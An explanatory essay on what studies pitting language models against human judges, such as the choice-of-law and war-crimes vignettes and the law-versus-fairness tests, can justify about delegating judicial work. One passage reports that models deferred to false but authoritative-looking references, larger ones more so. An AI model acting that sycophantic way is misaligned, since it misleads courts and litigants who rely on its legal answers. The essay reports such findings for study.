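# What experiments on language models as judges can and cannot justify about delegating judgment

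## What delegating judgment means and what a study must show

A language model is a computer program that continues a given text with words that plausibly follow it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Many lawyers and judges already use them to search, summarize and draft. Since 2025, researchers have also given models whole legal cases to decide and compared the results with the decisions of human judges. In one set of short test cases, the model followed the law 100% of the time and the judges 52%. People now cite figures like these to argue for handing part of a judge's work to a machine. The strength of those arguments depends on which part of the work is at stake, how much of it the machine would take over, and what the researchers measured.

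### The tasks of adjudication

Adjudication means deciding a legal dispute, which involves several tasks. Suppose a tenant sues her landlord for the return of a deposit. The judge has to find the facts, including whether the carpet was already stained when the tenant moved in and which of two witnesses is right. He also has to settle the law by determining which statute governs and whether its phrase "ordinary wear" covers a stain. Then he applies the law to the facts. If the tenant wins, the judge chooses a remedy, perhaps the deposit alone or the deposit plus a penalty. He also gives reasons, so that the losing side can see why it lost and a higher court can check the decision.

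Applying the law takes more judgment in some disputes than in others. A rule fixes the result once the judge has found the facts. For example, a claim that arrives after a thirty-day deadline fails. A standard, such as "reasonable care", requires the judge to weigh the circumstances.

A judge can do one of these tasks well and another badly, for example by stating the law perfectly but believing the wrong witness. Many of the experiments use vignettes, which are short written cases in which the researcher varies chosen details. The researcher has usually settled the facts in advance, so a perfect score is evidence of skill in applying law but hardly any evidence of skill in weighing testimony. Legislators have also distinguished between judicial tasks. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Law* that the European Union's AI Act treats certain systems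 as high-risk when judicial authorities use them to interpret facts and law or to apply law to facts, but excludes some purely administrative aids.

### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means giving a model some or all of a decision-maker's task. The mildest form is drafting help. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), a report to the UN General Assembly on the independence of judges, lists likely uses, including summarizing submissions and evidence, searching for precedents, producing templates, writing first drafts of opinions and proofreading.

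A model gives advice when its output bears on the question the judge must decide, such as a predicted outcome, a risk assessment, or the meaning of a disputed word. Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, consulted ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance case over an in-ground trampoline. But he rejects the idea of judges asking ChatGPT for the answer to the very question before the court, according to Harvard Law School's account of a panel discussion.

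A model can also make a first decision that a human reviews. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan for unemployment claims in Nevada in which a tool takes the hearing transcript and the documents and recommends that the state approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee then signs the decision or revises it. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, the lawyer and writer David Lat suggests that parties to minor cases, such as his own traffic ticket, could consent to a ruling by a "judge-bot" and keep a right of appeal to a human judge. In the fullest form of delegation, the model's decision is final.

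In practice these degrees are hard to separate. Nevada aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee with five minutes cannot reread the transcript of a long hearing, so her review may add very little to the recommendation. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, a 2025 set of guidelines for judges in the Sedona Conference Journal, warns of "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine's answer without checking it.

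Several American court systems forbid or discourage delegating decisions to AI. According to the D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First*, the District of Columbia courts adopted a policy in July 2025 that lets staff use AI tools for support but forbids them to delegate decision-making to those tools. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts describes interim guidance for the federal courts that cautions against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases. The headline experiments test a model working alone, which is the evidence one would want for letting a machine make the final decision. But the uses these courts allow involve a judge working with a model, and for those the useful comparison is between judges who have the tool and judges who do not.

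### How a language model produces a decision

The user writes a prompt, which might contain the facts of the deposit case, the statute and an instruction to name the winner. The program breaks the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

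The same prompt can give different answers because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Suppose that after the words "judgment for the" the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "tenant" and 0.2 to "landlord". Software that samples with those probabilities will name the landlord in about one run in five. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token. Even then, small rounding differences in the provider's machines can change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, so a random choice of words early on can affect everything after it.

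Changing the prompt changes the probabilities, even when no lawyer would think the change relevant. Carissa Chen, a doctoral student in economics, put 100 questions of legal interpretation to 16 commercial models in more than 800,000 queries. She reported at the Harvard Law School panel that telling a model that red is the best color in the world affected its answer on whether a tomato is a vegetable.

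The probabilities come from training. Developers adjust a very large set of internal numbers until the model predicts a huge body of text well, and then train it further to follow instructions. That text contains little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff, which was September 2021 for the original GPT-4, according to *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024). A model has no information about a later amendment to a statute unless the prompt includes it or the system can search for it. The problem with old cases is that the training data may already contain the judgment that a researcher is asking the model to reach.

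A model version is one fixed release with one set of internal numbers. "ChatGPT" is a product name, and the company behind it has released successive versions under that name. If a study reports only the product name, readers can't be sure which version the researchers tested.

A model generates the reasons in its opinion the same way it generates the rest of the text. They may be good legal reasons and still not accurately explain what produced the result. Eric Posner, a University of Chicago law professor who has run several of the experiments on AI judges, made this point in a lecture that UChicago News reported, and counted it among the main obstacles to replacing judges. According to Posner, human judges also give official reasons that differ from how they actually decide.

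### The chain from a score to a delegated task

The argument examined here is that a court may delegate task Y to a model because the model scored X in a study. People often go from the score to that conclusion in a single step. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, as if the result and the ability were the same thing. The legal version of the argument needs five steps, and the study itself must be sound before the first of them.

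That last requirement is internal validity, which means that an observed difference must come from the cause the researcher names. If judges are randomly assigned one of two versions of a case file that differ only in whether the defendant is likeable or repellent, a gap between the two groups' decisions is good evidence that sympathy matters. A gap between judges and a model is harder to interpret, because the judges may have been in a hurry or read instructions that differed from the prompt. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds problems specific to AI studies, such as a provider updating the model halfway through, or people in the group without the tool secretly using one.

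**First, the score has to measure legal correctness.** This is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a test result supports claims about what one wants to know. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Bar examiners, for example, assume that a person who passes can apply the same skills to a client's problem, but nobody is entitled to assume that about a model.

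In legal experiments, construct validity depends largely on the answer key, meaning whatever the researchers treat as the correct decision. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025) begins with baseball's electronic umpire, the one robot judge whose superior accuracy everybody accepts. Human umpires get about 8% of ball-and-strike calls wrong. They also tend to call a "ball" when a pitch only clips the edge of the official strike zone. Under the written rule that pitch is arguably a strike, but players and fans expect the umpire's call, so it is unclear whether the umpire is mistaken or the written rule is the wrong answer key. The same question applies to Posner's finding that judges in a war crimes case responded somewhat to how sympathetic the defendant was, while the models did not. The models showed formalism, deciding by the stated legal rule alone, and scoring formalism measures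 correctness only if the formalist decision is the right one. Experiments on hard cases, where law and fairness conflict, also bear on construct validity, as do attempts to grade decisions without an agreed right answer.

One of Hasday's proposals for getting around the problem is to score judges and models by how well each matches the decisions of appellate judges. Another relies on the Condorcet jury theorem, under which a majority of judges is right more often than a single judge of the same ability, provided that each is right more often than wrong and they err independently. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority will be right about 78% of the time, so a model that reliably reproduced the majority view would be right more often than one judge sitting alone. But judges who went through similar training and read the same precedents are unlikely to err independently.

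**The test cases have to resemble the real ones.** External validity is whether a finding holds for people, tasks and settings other than those in the study. A real judge works from the full record of pleadings, evidence, testimony, briefs and case history. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The most important evidence for this link comes from comparisons between short summaries and full records. Studies that ask models to predict past judgments use real disputes, but the models may have seen the published opinions in training, whereas they would not have seen the outcome of a new case.

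**The result has to hold in single cases.** A model that is right in 95% of 1,000 cases is wrong in 50, and a litigant cannot tell from the average whether hers is one of them. The errors may also be concentrated in unusual disputes. Even a perfect score leaves room for doubt, because a model with a true error rate of 6% would still get through 50 independent test cases without a mistake about one time in twenty. Running one case 50 times is not equivalent to testing 50 cases. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The studies to consult here go beyond the agreement rate, the share of cases in which model and court reach the same result, and examine the pattern of disagreements.

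**The result has to hold for the version that the court deploys.** *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study as informative about one specific configuration of model, task and users. A success or failure in an old version does not necessarily carry over to a new one. Repeating the same cases across runs, wordings and releases shows how widely a result holds.

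**The result must also hold once people use the system.** A judge may correct the model's mistakes, adopt them, or reject its good advice. According to Sun and colleagues, most of the published evidence on legal models comes from benchmarks, prototypes and offline experiments, which rarely measure long-term use, recovery from error or the burden of review. Field trials can measure these, and one is under way with working judges in Pakistan. Satterthwaite welcomes such trials partly because they could reveal unexpected risks.

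Someone who is 80% sure of each of the five links, given that the earlier ones hold, should be about 33% sure of the whole chain, because the probabilities multiply (0.8 to the fifth power). These numbers are only illustrative. If the chain is weak, the score alone is a poor reason to expect delegation to go well, though that does not show it would go badly.

### What an experiment cannot settle

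Suppose all five links held. Two questions would remain open, and more data of the same kind would not close them.

One is whether a machine may hold judicial authority at all. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposes a test that sounds empirical. If software regularly wins opinion-writing contests against human judges, and engineers can protect it from hacking, we should in principle accept it as a judge, even though no human judgment lies behind its opinions. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* grants that an AI judge might reach the same outcomes as human judges but still objects to it. On this view, we expect a judge to reach the right outcome for the right reason, and statistical correlation is not such a reason. The two sides could therefore agree about who won every contest and still disagree about whether to appoint the software. Constitutions also govern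 who may exercise judicial power, and test results do not change those rules.

The other question is whether the losing party is owed a human decision. Experiments can supply relevant facts, such as how often each kind of judge errs or whether people who lose before a machine feel they had a hearing. But even if nine in ten losing parties were content with a machine's decision, the tenth might still be entitled to a human one.

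Satterthwaite holds that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal requires access to a human judge. Some of the judges she consulted argued that only a human finding of guilt respects a criminal defendant's dignity, and others pointed to the sensitivity that family cases require. She extends the point to small claims, where a litigant may depend heavily on a sum that looks trivial to others. Posner expressed a similar preference about evenly balanced cases in a lecture reported by UChicago News: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." That preference cannot rest on accuracy, because a coin flip is equally accurate whether or not a human makes it.

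The legal scholar Aziz Huq makes the main argument on the other side. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he examines four possible grounds for a right to have a human decide: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the lack of reasoned and individual consideration, and harmful effects on society. He finds that none of them justifies a general right, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) think that people who argue from the failings of human deciders are far too optimistic about machines when the decision concerns a person.

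Huq's claim covers only predictive machine learning, applied to decisions that officials make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as welfare, bail and sentencing. He excludes many matters that courts now resolve by trial, and he would keep machines away from decisions that call for morally charged judgment, which a contested trial often requires.

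## Short test cases first given to judges

The figures of 100% and 52% come from a vignette about a car accident. Law professors Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann wrote it to test human judges, and Eric Posner and Shivam Saran later gave it to a language model. Posner and Saran had already done the same with an older vignette about a war crimes appeal. The researchers who designed the two original experiments built the cases to find out how much of what judges decide the law explains, not to study AI.

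### The war crimes appeal

For *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) slightly altered a real appeal from an international tribunal and gave US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide it. There were 32 judges according to the original article and 31 according to later papers. The researchers invented the briefs, which focused on one easily understood point of law.

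The researchers varied two details. In some files a precedent, an earlier decision on the same point, supported the lower court's ruling, and in others it went against it. Some files portrayed the defendant sympathetically and others did not, although this had no legal bearing on the appeal. Combining the two details gave four versions of the file, a 2 by 2 design, and each judge saw only one.

Law professors who answered a survey about the experiment expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. But the precedent had no detectable effect, while judges upheld the lower court's decision 45 percentage points more often for one defendant than for the other. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

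With only about 16 judges on each side of the comparison, a gap of 45 points has a margin of error of roughly 30 points in either direction, so the effect of sympathy could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 75 points. The finding about precedent is just as imprecise, and the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of 20 points.

Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same file to 91 students at elite American law schools and got the opposite result. The students' decisions varied with the precedent and not with the defendant. The researchers wanted to know whether students could stand in for judges, who are hard to recruit, and concluded that they could not, at least in studies of legal reasoning.

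Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then ran the experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but the portrait of the defendant did not, so the model behaved like the students and unlike the judges. Posner and Saran also tried rewording the prompt in various ways to make the model decide more like the judges, but this didn't work.

The experiment has no answer key, so it does not show that GPT-4o passed a test the judges failed. It measures how much each detail changes the decision, and somebody still has to decide how much it should. Spamann and Klöhn describe their precedent as weak, so a good judge might reasonably have given it little weight, and a decision-maker strongly affected by it might have read too much into it. The effect of sympathy is easier to assess, since hardly anyone thinks that a likeable war criminal deserves a different ruling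 on a point of law. Posner and Saran do conclude that the model followed the law more accurately than the judges. They add that most people would agree that the students it resembled were not qualified to be judges.

### The car accident

The second experiment does have an answer key because it tests a narrower question. When people from one state have an accident in another, a court must decide which state's law governs the claim. This decision, called choice of law, can determine who wins.

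*The Real Risk of Forum Shopping* recounts a famous example, *Babcock v. Jackson*, decided in New York in 1963. Two New Yorkers were traveling in Ontario when the driver's carelessness caused a crash. Ontario, unlike New York, had a statute that barred an injured guest passenger from recovering any damages from the driver.

The older approach, *lex loci delicti* or "the accident rule", applies the law of the place of the accident. Its best-known defender was Joseph Beale, a Harvard professor who led the drafting of the first *Restatement of Conflict of Laws*, an influential 1934 summary. As *What a Third Restatement of Conflict of Laws Can Do* explains, Beale thought that each event falls under the law of exactly one territory. The court only has to find where the last event needed for the claim took place, which for an accident claim is the place of injury. In *Babcock*, the accident rule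 leads to Ontario law, so the passenger gets nothing.

The New York court applied New York law instead. It cited critics of Beale's approach and a draft of the second Restatement, under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. To identify that state, a judge considers where the injury happened, but also where the careless conduct took place, where the parties live and where their relationship is centered.

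Some states still use the accident rule and others use the standard. A federal court that hears a claim under state law has to follow the choice-of-law approach of the state in which it sits. *Archimedes-AUEB at SemEval-2024 Task 5* (2024) reproduces a student exam question that includes this requirement. The requirement let Klerman and Spamann change the legal test without changing the facts of the accident. They could place the judge in Wyoming, which uses the accident rule, or in South Dakota, which uses the standard.

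Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes each and realistic materials. They preregistered the study, recording their plan before collecting the data so that they could not quietly change it to fit the results. The case concerned a passenger who was hurt while a friend was giving him a ride. Klerman and Spamann varied the location of the court, whether the accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska or the reverse, and whether the file favored the plaintiff or the defendant in legally irrelevant ways. Each detail had two options, which made eight versions, and seven or eight judges decided each version.

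For a judge in Wyoming, the correct answer is the law of the state where the accident happened. For a judge in South Dakota, it is the law of the state where both friends live, as in *Babcock*. The South Dakota answer is less firm because it depends on balancing competing considerations. The second Restatement also has a starting presumption for such cases. *Forty-plus Years of Iowa Choice-of-law Precedent* describes Iowa's version, under which the law of the state of injury governs by default. A South Dakota judge who started from that presumption and saw too little reason to depart from it would apply the law of the accident state, and her answer would count as wrong in the study. The exam question describes the result of such balancing as "less predictable", and its own correct answer uses the accident rule.

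The judges' decisions were much less orderly than legal theory suggests. In the published abstract, Klerman and Spamann report "at best weak evidence" that the law mattered or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. They found no effect of sympathy. One state's law capped damages and the other's allowed full compensation. To the researchers' surprise, many judges chose full compensation even where the law seemed to require the cap, as they report in a 2021 draft. They were also surprised that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to choose the law of the state where the accident happened anyway, which they report in a 2023 summary of the study.

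The conclusion about rules and standards is fragile. In the abstract of a 2019 draft, Klerman and Spamann claimed "stronger evidence" that rules constrain more than standards. They withdrew that claim in the published version, though both versions were based on the same 61 judges.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the accident case to GPT-5, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4o. They used Klerman and Spamann's definition of an error as a departure from the law. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro made no errors in any version, whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. The 52% is the overall figure for the 61 judges, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*

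### What 52% means when there are two answers

There were only two possible answers, Kansas law and Nebraska law, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The federal judges were right 52% of the time, in 32 of 61 decisions. With so few judges, the uncertainty range is about 40% to 65%, so this measure does not show that they did better than chance.

Because the experiment balanced its eight versions, several quite different ways of deciding lead to the same overall score, so that score doesn't mean the judges were guessing. The table shows what each way of deciding would produce if equal numbers of judges had seen each version.

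| How the judge decides | Correct under the accident rule | Correct under the standard | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the state of the accident | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always picks the state with full compensation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Applies the assigned test as the key does | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A judge in the second row applies a respectable legal rule perfectly, but in half the cases it is the wrong state's rule. A judge in the third row has a firm view about injured passengers. Klerman and Spamann's findings suggest that the real judges were a mix of the types in all four rows. If the judges in South Dakota leaned toward the state of the accident, fewer than half of them matched the key, and somewhat more than 52% of the judges in Wyoming must have matched it to bring the total up. *Silicon Formalism* does report that judges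 followed the law more often under the rule, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Sympathy swayed the judges in the war crimes appeal. Klerman and Spamann looked for the same effect in the accident case, where the 52% comes from, and did not find it. The table helps correct a common misreading that overlooks this difference. Lawtee Blog, for example, describes the human judges as swayed by sympathy and storytelling, while the model kept to the rules.

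Both percentages, including GPT-5's perfect score, measure only one step in a lawsuit, which is choosing between Kansas and Nebraska law when the facts are given. The comparison did not test deciding whether the driver was careless, how badly he had hurt his friend, or which of them was telling the truth.

### What the random variation proves

Spamann and Klöhn randomly assigned judges to different versions of their appeal, so they can say that the portrayal of the defendant influenced decisions, even though no judge mentioned it in writing. They could not have learned this by asking the judges for their reasons.

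The same inference is easier to draw about a model, because a judge who has decided one version of the case cannot consider the next afresh. A model starts each run from the prompt alone, so researchers can give it every version as many times as they like and see directly how its decisions differ when only the defendant changes. The finding that GPT-4o disregarded sympathy in this appeal is therefore good evidence about how GPT-4o decides this appeal.

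A result from one test case is poor evidence about the next. Sympathy had a large effect on federal judges in the war crimes appeal but no visible effect on federal judges in the car accident case, even though Spamann helped design both experiments and the judges had about the same amount of time.

The gap between the judges and GPT-5 is weaker evidence still, because researchers cannot randomly assign participants to be judges or computer programs, and the two differ in many ways at once. The judges had 50 minutes, no real litigant, and no law clerk to research the technical question first, as a clerk normally would in their own chambers. GPT-5 may have had advantages too. For example, Klerman and Spamann's published article may have been in its training data. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap. Holste and Spamann (2025) argue in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial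 Decision-Making* that we can plausibly learn how judges behave in court only from fairly realistic experiments with real judges. The accident study does well by that standard, but it still replaces most of a judge's working conditions.

Neither percentage is an error rate for a court's caseload. To estimate that, a researcher would have to draw cases at random from the court's files and know the right answer to each. The 52% comes from a case Klerman and Spamann invented, in which the accident and the parties' home fall in different states. They designed it that way because only such a case can show which test a judge is applying. In an ordinary crash, the driver, the passenger and the road all belong to one state, so judges applying different tests would usually agree, and even one who always picked the state of the accident would be right.

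### Four hundred clean runs of one case

Running a model costs little money, so researchers can repeat a case hundreds of times. What 400 runs without an error show depends on what those runs are a sample of, even though the record sounds far more impressive than 61 judges deciding once each.

If a model's true error rate on a case is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When no errors appear, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher error rate would give no errors less than 5% of the time, so the researcher can reasonably rule it out.

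The bound is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 400 runs without an error, the upper bound is 3/400, or 0.75%.

The 400 runs give strong evidence only about how often this model version, with this prompt, would get this case wrong. It is reasonable to treat the runs as independent because the software makes fresh random choices in each one. But they all share the same training, prompt and legal problem, so rerunning a car accident case, however many times, would not reveal whether the model misunderstands inheritance law.

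In a hypothetical court that hears 100 kinds of dispute in equal numbers, a model always decides 90 kinds correctly and the other ten incorrectly, so its overall error rate is 10%. A researcher picks one kind at random and tests the model on it 400 times. She has a 90% chance of seeing no errors, in which case she will calculate an upper bound of 0.75% on the error rate. That bound is correct, but only for the kind of dispute she picked. Another 4,000 runs would tighten it but provide no evidence about the other 99 kinds.

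The accident experiment's eight versions are variations on one dispute, so they amount to a sample of one. A single success rules out only failure rates above 95%. Generously counting the versions as eight separate cases lowers that bound to 31%, using the exact formula because the approximation 3/*n* is too rough for so few cases. Both bounds assume that somebody drew the cases at random from the court's work, which nobody did.

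To lower the bound for a whole court to 1%, a researcher would need about 300 different cases drawn at random, each with a reliable answer key, and the model would have to get all of them right. One run of each case would be enough, and the answer keys would be the main expense.

The 61 judges had different training and careers, so their decisions give some evidence about federal judges in general, at least on this case, whereas 61 runs of a model give evidence about one model version. When one judge misapplies the standard, another may still get it right, but if every courtroom relied on the same model and it had the standard wrong, every passenger with that claim would lose in the same way.

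### Wise departures and plain mistakes

Posner and Saran do not claim that 100% is better than 52%. They write in *Silicon Formalism* that the judges' departures from the law "may not always reflect true lawlessness". A standard gives judges discretion, so they may reach results that a surface reading of the law would not suggest. Posner and Saran end the paper by asking whether models that never depart from the law are better or worse than human judges. In an earlier post about the war crimes experiment, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they conclude that AI should support human judgment rather than replicate it, though they say Claude wrote the post and they edited it lightly.

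The defense of the judges has some force. Legislators cannot foresee every case, and people have long valued judges who notice when a sensible law is about to produce an unreasonable result. The lean toward full compensation would be consistent with this. Perhaps some judges saw that a cap on damages would limit what an injured passenger received, and found a way around it.

Other results don't fit well with the idea that judges soften the law out of fairness. In South Dakota, where the judges had discretion, they tended to choose the law of the state where the accident happened, as the older, mechanical rule would have required. That looks more like habit, or reliance on the Restatement's presumption, than fairness. In Wyoming, the accident rule left the judges no discretion, but their decisions were still less predictable than Spamann and Klerman expected. And if judges were bending the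 law to help deserving people, their decisions should have depended on how deserving the people in the file appeared, but this made no detectable difference.

Some departures may be errors rather than exercises of discretion, for example if a judge mixes up where the parties live. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, the judges were inconsistent in the choice-of-law case and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong. Even a deliberate departure is hard to defend when the judge conceals it. If she writes that the cap would be unjust here, the losing side can appeal and a higher court can decide whether she was entitled to think so. The opinions in the war crimes appeal never mentioned the defendant's characteristics, so the losing side had no such chance to challenge the reasoning.

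The experiments cannot show how many departures were of each kind. Holste and Spamann make a related point that applies across the field: when the details researchers vary explain only a little of what judges decide, the rest could come from legal considerations that nobody measured or from influences unrelated to law. They also call the effect of law in the few direct experiments "puzzlingly weak".

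The 52% figure counts both accidental and deliberate departures as errors. A follow-up could separate them by showing each judge the answer key and its reasoning afterwards, then asking whether she wants to change her decision. A judge who had slipped would presumably correct herself, while one who had departed on purpose would defend her decision.

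## Hard cases and conflicts between law and fairness

A model that decides every routine case correctly may still do badly on hard cases, because they require abilities that routine cases don't test. Imprecise wording is one source of difficulty among others. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) notes that interpreting a statute or a contract is usually straightforward, and that disputes arise when the text is imprecise or ambiguous.

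### What makes a case hard

The tenant's suit for her deposit could be a hard case for any of five reasons. The statute may use a vague term, such as "ordinary wear", and the stain on her carpet may fall between wear and damage. Authorities may conflict, for example if one appeals court requires landlords to list their deductions in writing, another accepts a phone call, and no higher court has chosen between them. The law may have a gap, because the legislature wrote about cash deposits and this tenant bought an insurance policy instead. A clear rule may produce an unjust result, for example if she missed the filing deadline by a day because she was in hospital. Or the law may be simple but the facts disputed, so that the outcome depends on whether the judge believes her or the landlord.

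Skill with one of these difficulties may not carry over to another. Resolving conflicting authorities, for example, requires knowing which sources outrank others and which are still in force. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, count this among the basic demands of judicial work. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) reports that models tended to rely on a false but authoritative-looking reference when it contradicted what they had learned in training, and that larger models did so more.

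The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard account of vague terms in a 1958 essay. In his example, a rule bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the clear instances the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He thought existing law does not settle cases in the penumbra, so the judge has to choose an answer by considering what the rule is for, and in doing so makes a little new law.

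Ronald Dworkin, Hart's successor at Oxford, replied that hard cases have right answers too. In his 1975 article *Hard Cases*, he argued that one side may have a right to win even when no settled rule decides the matter. The judge has to discover that right by asking which principles best justify the law as a whole. One of his examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a young man who murdered his grandfather to inherit under the will. The statute on wills did not disqualify him, but the court denied him the inheritance on the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong, which Dworkin regarded as already part of the law. He did not think anyone could prove the right answer in such a case, and he expected competent lawyers to go on disagreeing.

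The dispute between Hart and Dworkin affects what a court would be delegating. If Hart is right, a court that gives a model penumbral cases also gives it a small power to make law, and no accuracy score can justify that. If Dworkin is right, a model that decides a hard case wrongly denies someone a win they were legally entitled to. On either view, researchers have no answer key that all competent lawyers would accept.

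### Following the law or doing justice

Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, call a case hard when a legal rule conflicts with fairness in the particular situation. In four preregistered experiments, they tested whether having to write reasons changes people's willingness to depart from the rule. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, then tested GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on this kind of conflict. The study's six vignette experiments cover about 50,000 decisions and compare the models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

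Unlike the models, the people balanced law against fairness. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning. When told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. In the case of the tenant in hospital, such a model would reject her claim under the first instruction and allow it under the second, whereas a judge might weigh how late she was and whether the delay had harmed the landlord.

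Requiring reasons or supplying precedents influenced the human participants but had little effect on the models. The models became somewhat less formalist when prompts raised sympathy for a litigant or asked them to predict what judges would decide, but they remained far more rigid than people. Their decisions also showed much less noise, meaning variation between decisions on the same case that nothing in the case explains.

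Some of the contrast may come from comparing a group with an individual. If 60 judges out of 100 enforce a deadline and 40 excuse the delay, the group appears to balance law and fairness even if no single judge does. A model that gives the same answer in every run behaves like one consistent judge, who would also look rigid. But this can't explain why precedents and the duty to give reasons had so little effect, so those findings are better evidence of a real difference.

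The results also show how much depends on who writes the prompt. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden propose a "law of conservation of judgment", under which value judgments removed from one stage of a decision reappear at another. Here they reappear in the prompt, so a court administrator who writes "apply the law" has settled thousands of conflicts between law and fairness in advance, probably without noticing.

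Even an instruction to "apply the law" does not clearly exclude fairness. Many procedural codes let a judge excuse a late filing for good cause, and the court in *Riggs* treated a principle of fairness as law. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) describes how a non-formalist judge might cite access to justice and the purpose of a harsh procedural rule to accept an appeal that the rule would bar. Those are legal arguments, so in some legal systems a model that never considers them has misapplied the law.

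The same rigidity appears in work on contracts. *AI and the Law*, Katz's summary of his research, reports that people sometimes waive their contractual rights, or even share a loss, when the other side faces real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it treated strict enforcement as legally and morally correct.

All these models are now more than a year old. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers and law professors wrote three judgments. One gave the court's recorded decision, one applied the statute without regard to the circumstances, and one argued from the human story on legal grounds that the record did not support. The researchers then checked which judgment each model's outcome was closest to.

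GPT-5.6's answer was closest to the court's decision in 94% of the 128 evaluation cases and Claude Sonnet 5's in 84%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 in between. The four models missed 53 times in total, and 39 of those misses were toward the rigid judgment. The smaller, open-weight Qwen3.8-27B missed in 45% of cases, and about two thirds of its misses were toward unsupported grounds instead.

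Newer models still lean toward the rule, but only in a small minority of cases. The two studies also set different tasks. Katz and Zamir chose cases where law and fairness conflict, whereas the law usually lets a criminal court weigh the circumstances when it picks a sentence. Coming closest to one of three judgments is a lenient test, and GPT-5.6 matched the exact sentence less often, in 85% of cases.

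### What counts as reasonable

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) tested how models handle a standard by putting 25 questions about reasonable quantities to 26 models and 500 people. The questions included how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering for repairs and how many minutes a traffic stop should take. The study asked about half the people for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal amount. Each model answered every question 20 times. Because the questions have no single correct answer, the study compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread of the people's.

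The models' answers generally fell within the human range. In an earlier version of the paper, Patel and colleagues report that the models' answers were systematically higher or lower than the human answers on 19 questions, but the separation was extreme on only four. The spread of answers differed significantly on 20 questions, usually because the models' answers clustered tightly. For example, most models answered 24 hours on the landlord question, and they mostly gave the same figure for traffic stops, where human answers varied by several minutes.

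Some differences seemed to favor the government or companies. The models' median answer for how long the government may detain an immigrant before removal was 90 days, compared with 10 for the people. Asked what share of its profits a car maker should spend on extra safety features, the models answered 5% and the people 15%. The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents than to those of other groups.

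A simpler explanation for part of this may be that the models repeated rules from their training data when the question asked for a judgment. California law requires a landlord to give 24 hours' written notice in most cases, and US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove a person after a final order. A lawyer might also repeat those rules, and on those two questions that would be a reasonable answer. But this doesn't explain the figure for safety spending, and a court that applied one remembered number to every spill, delay or detention would turn the standard into a rule.

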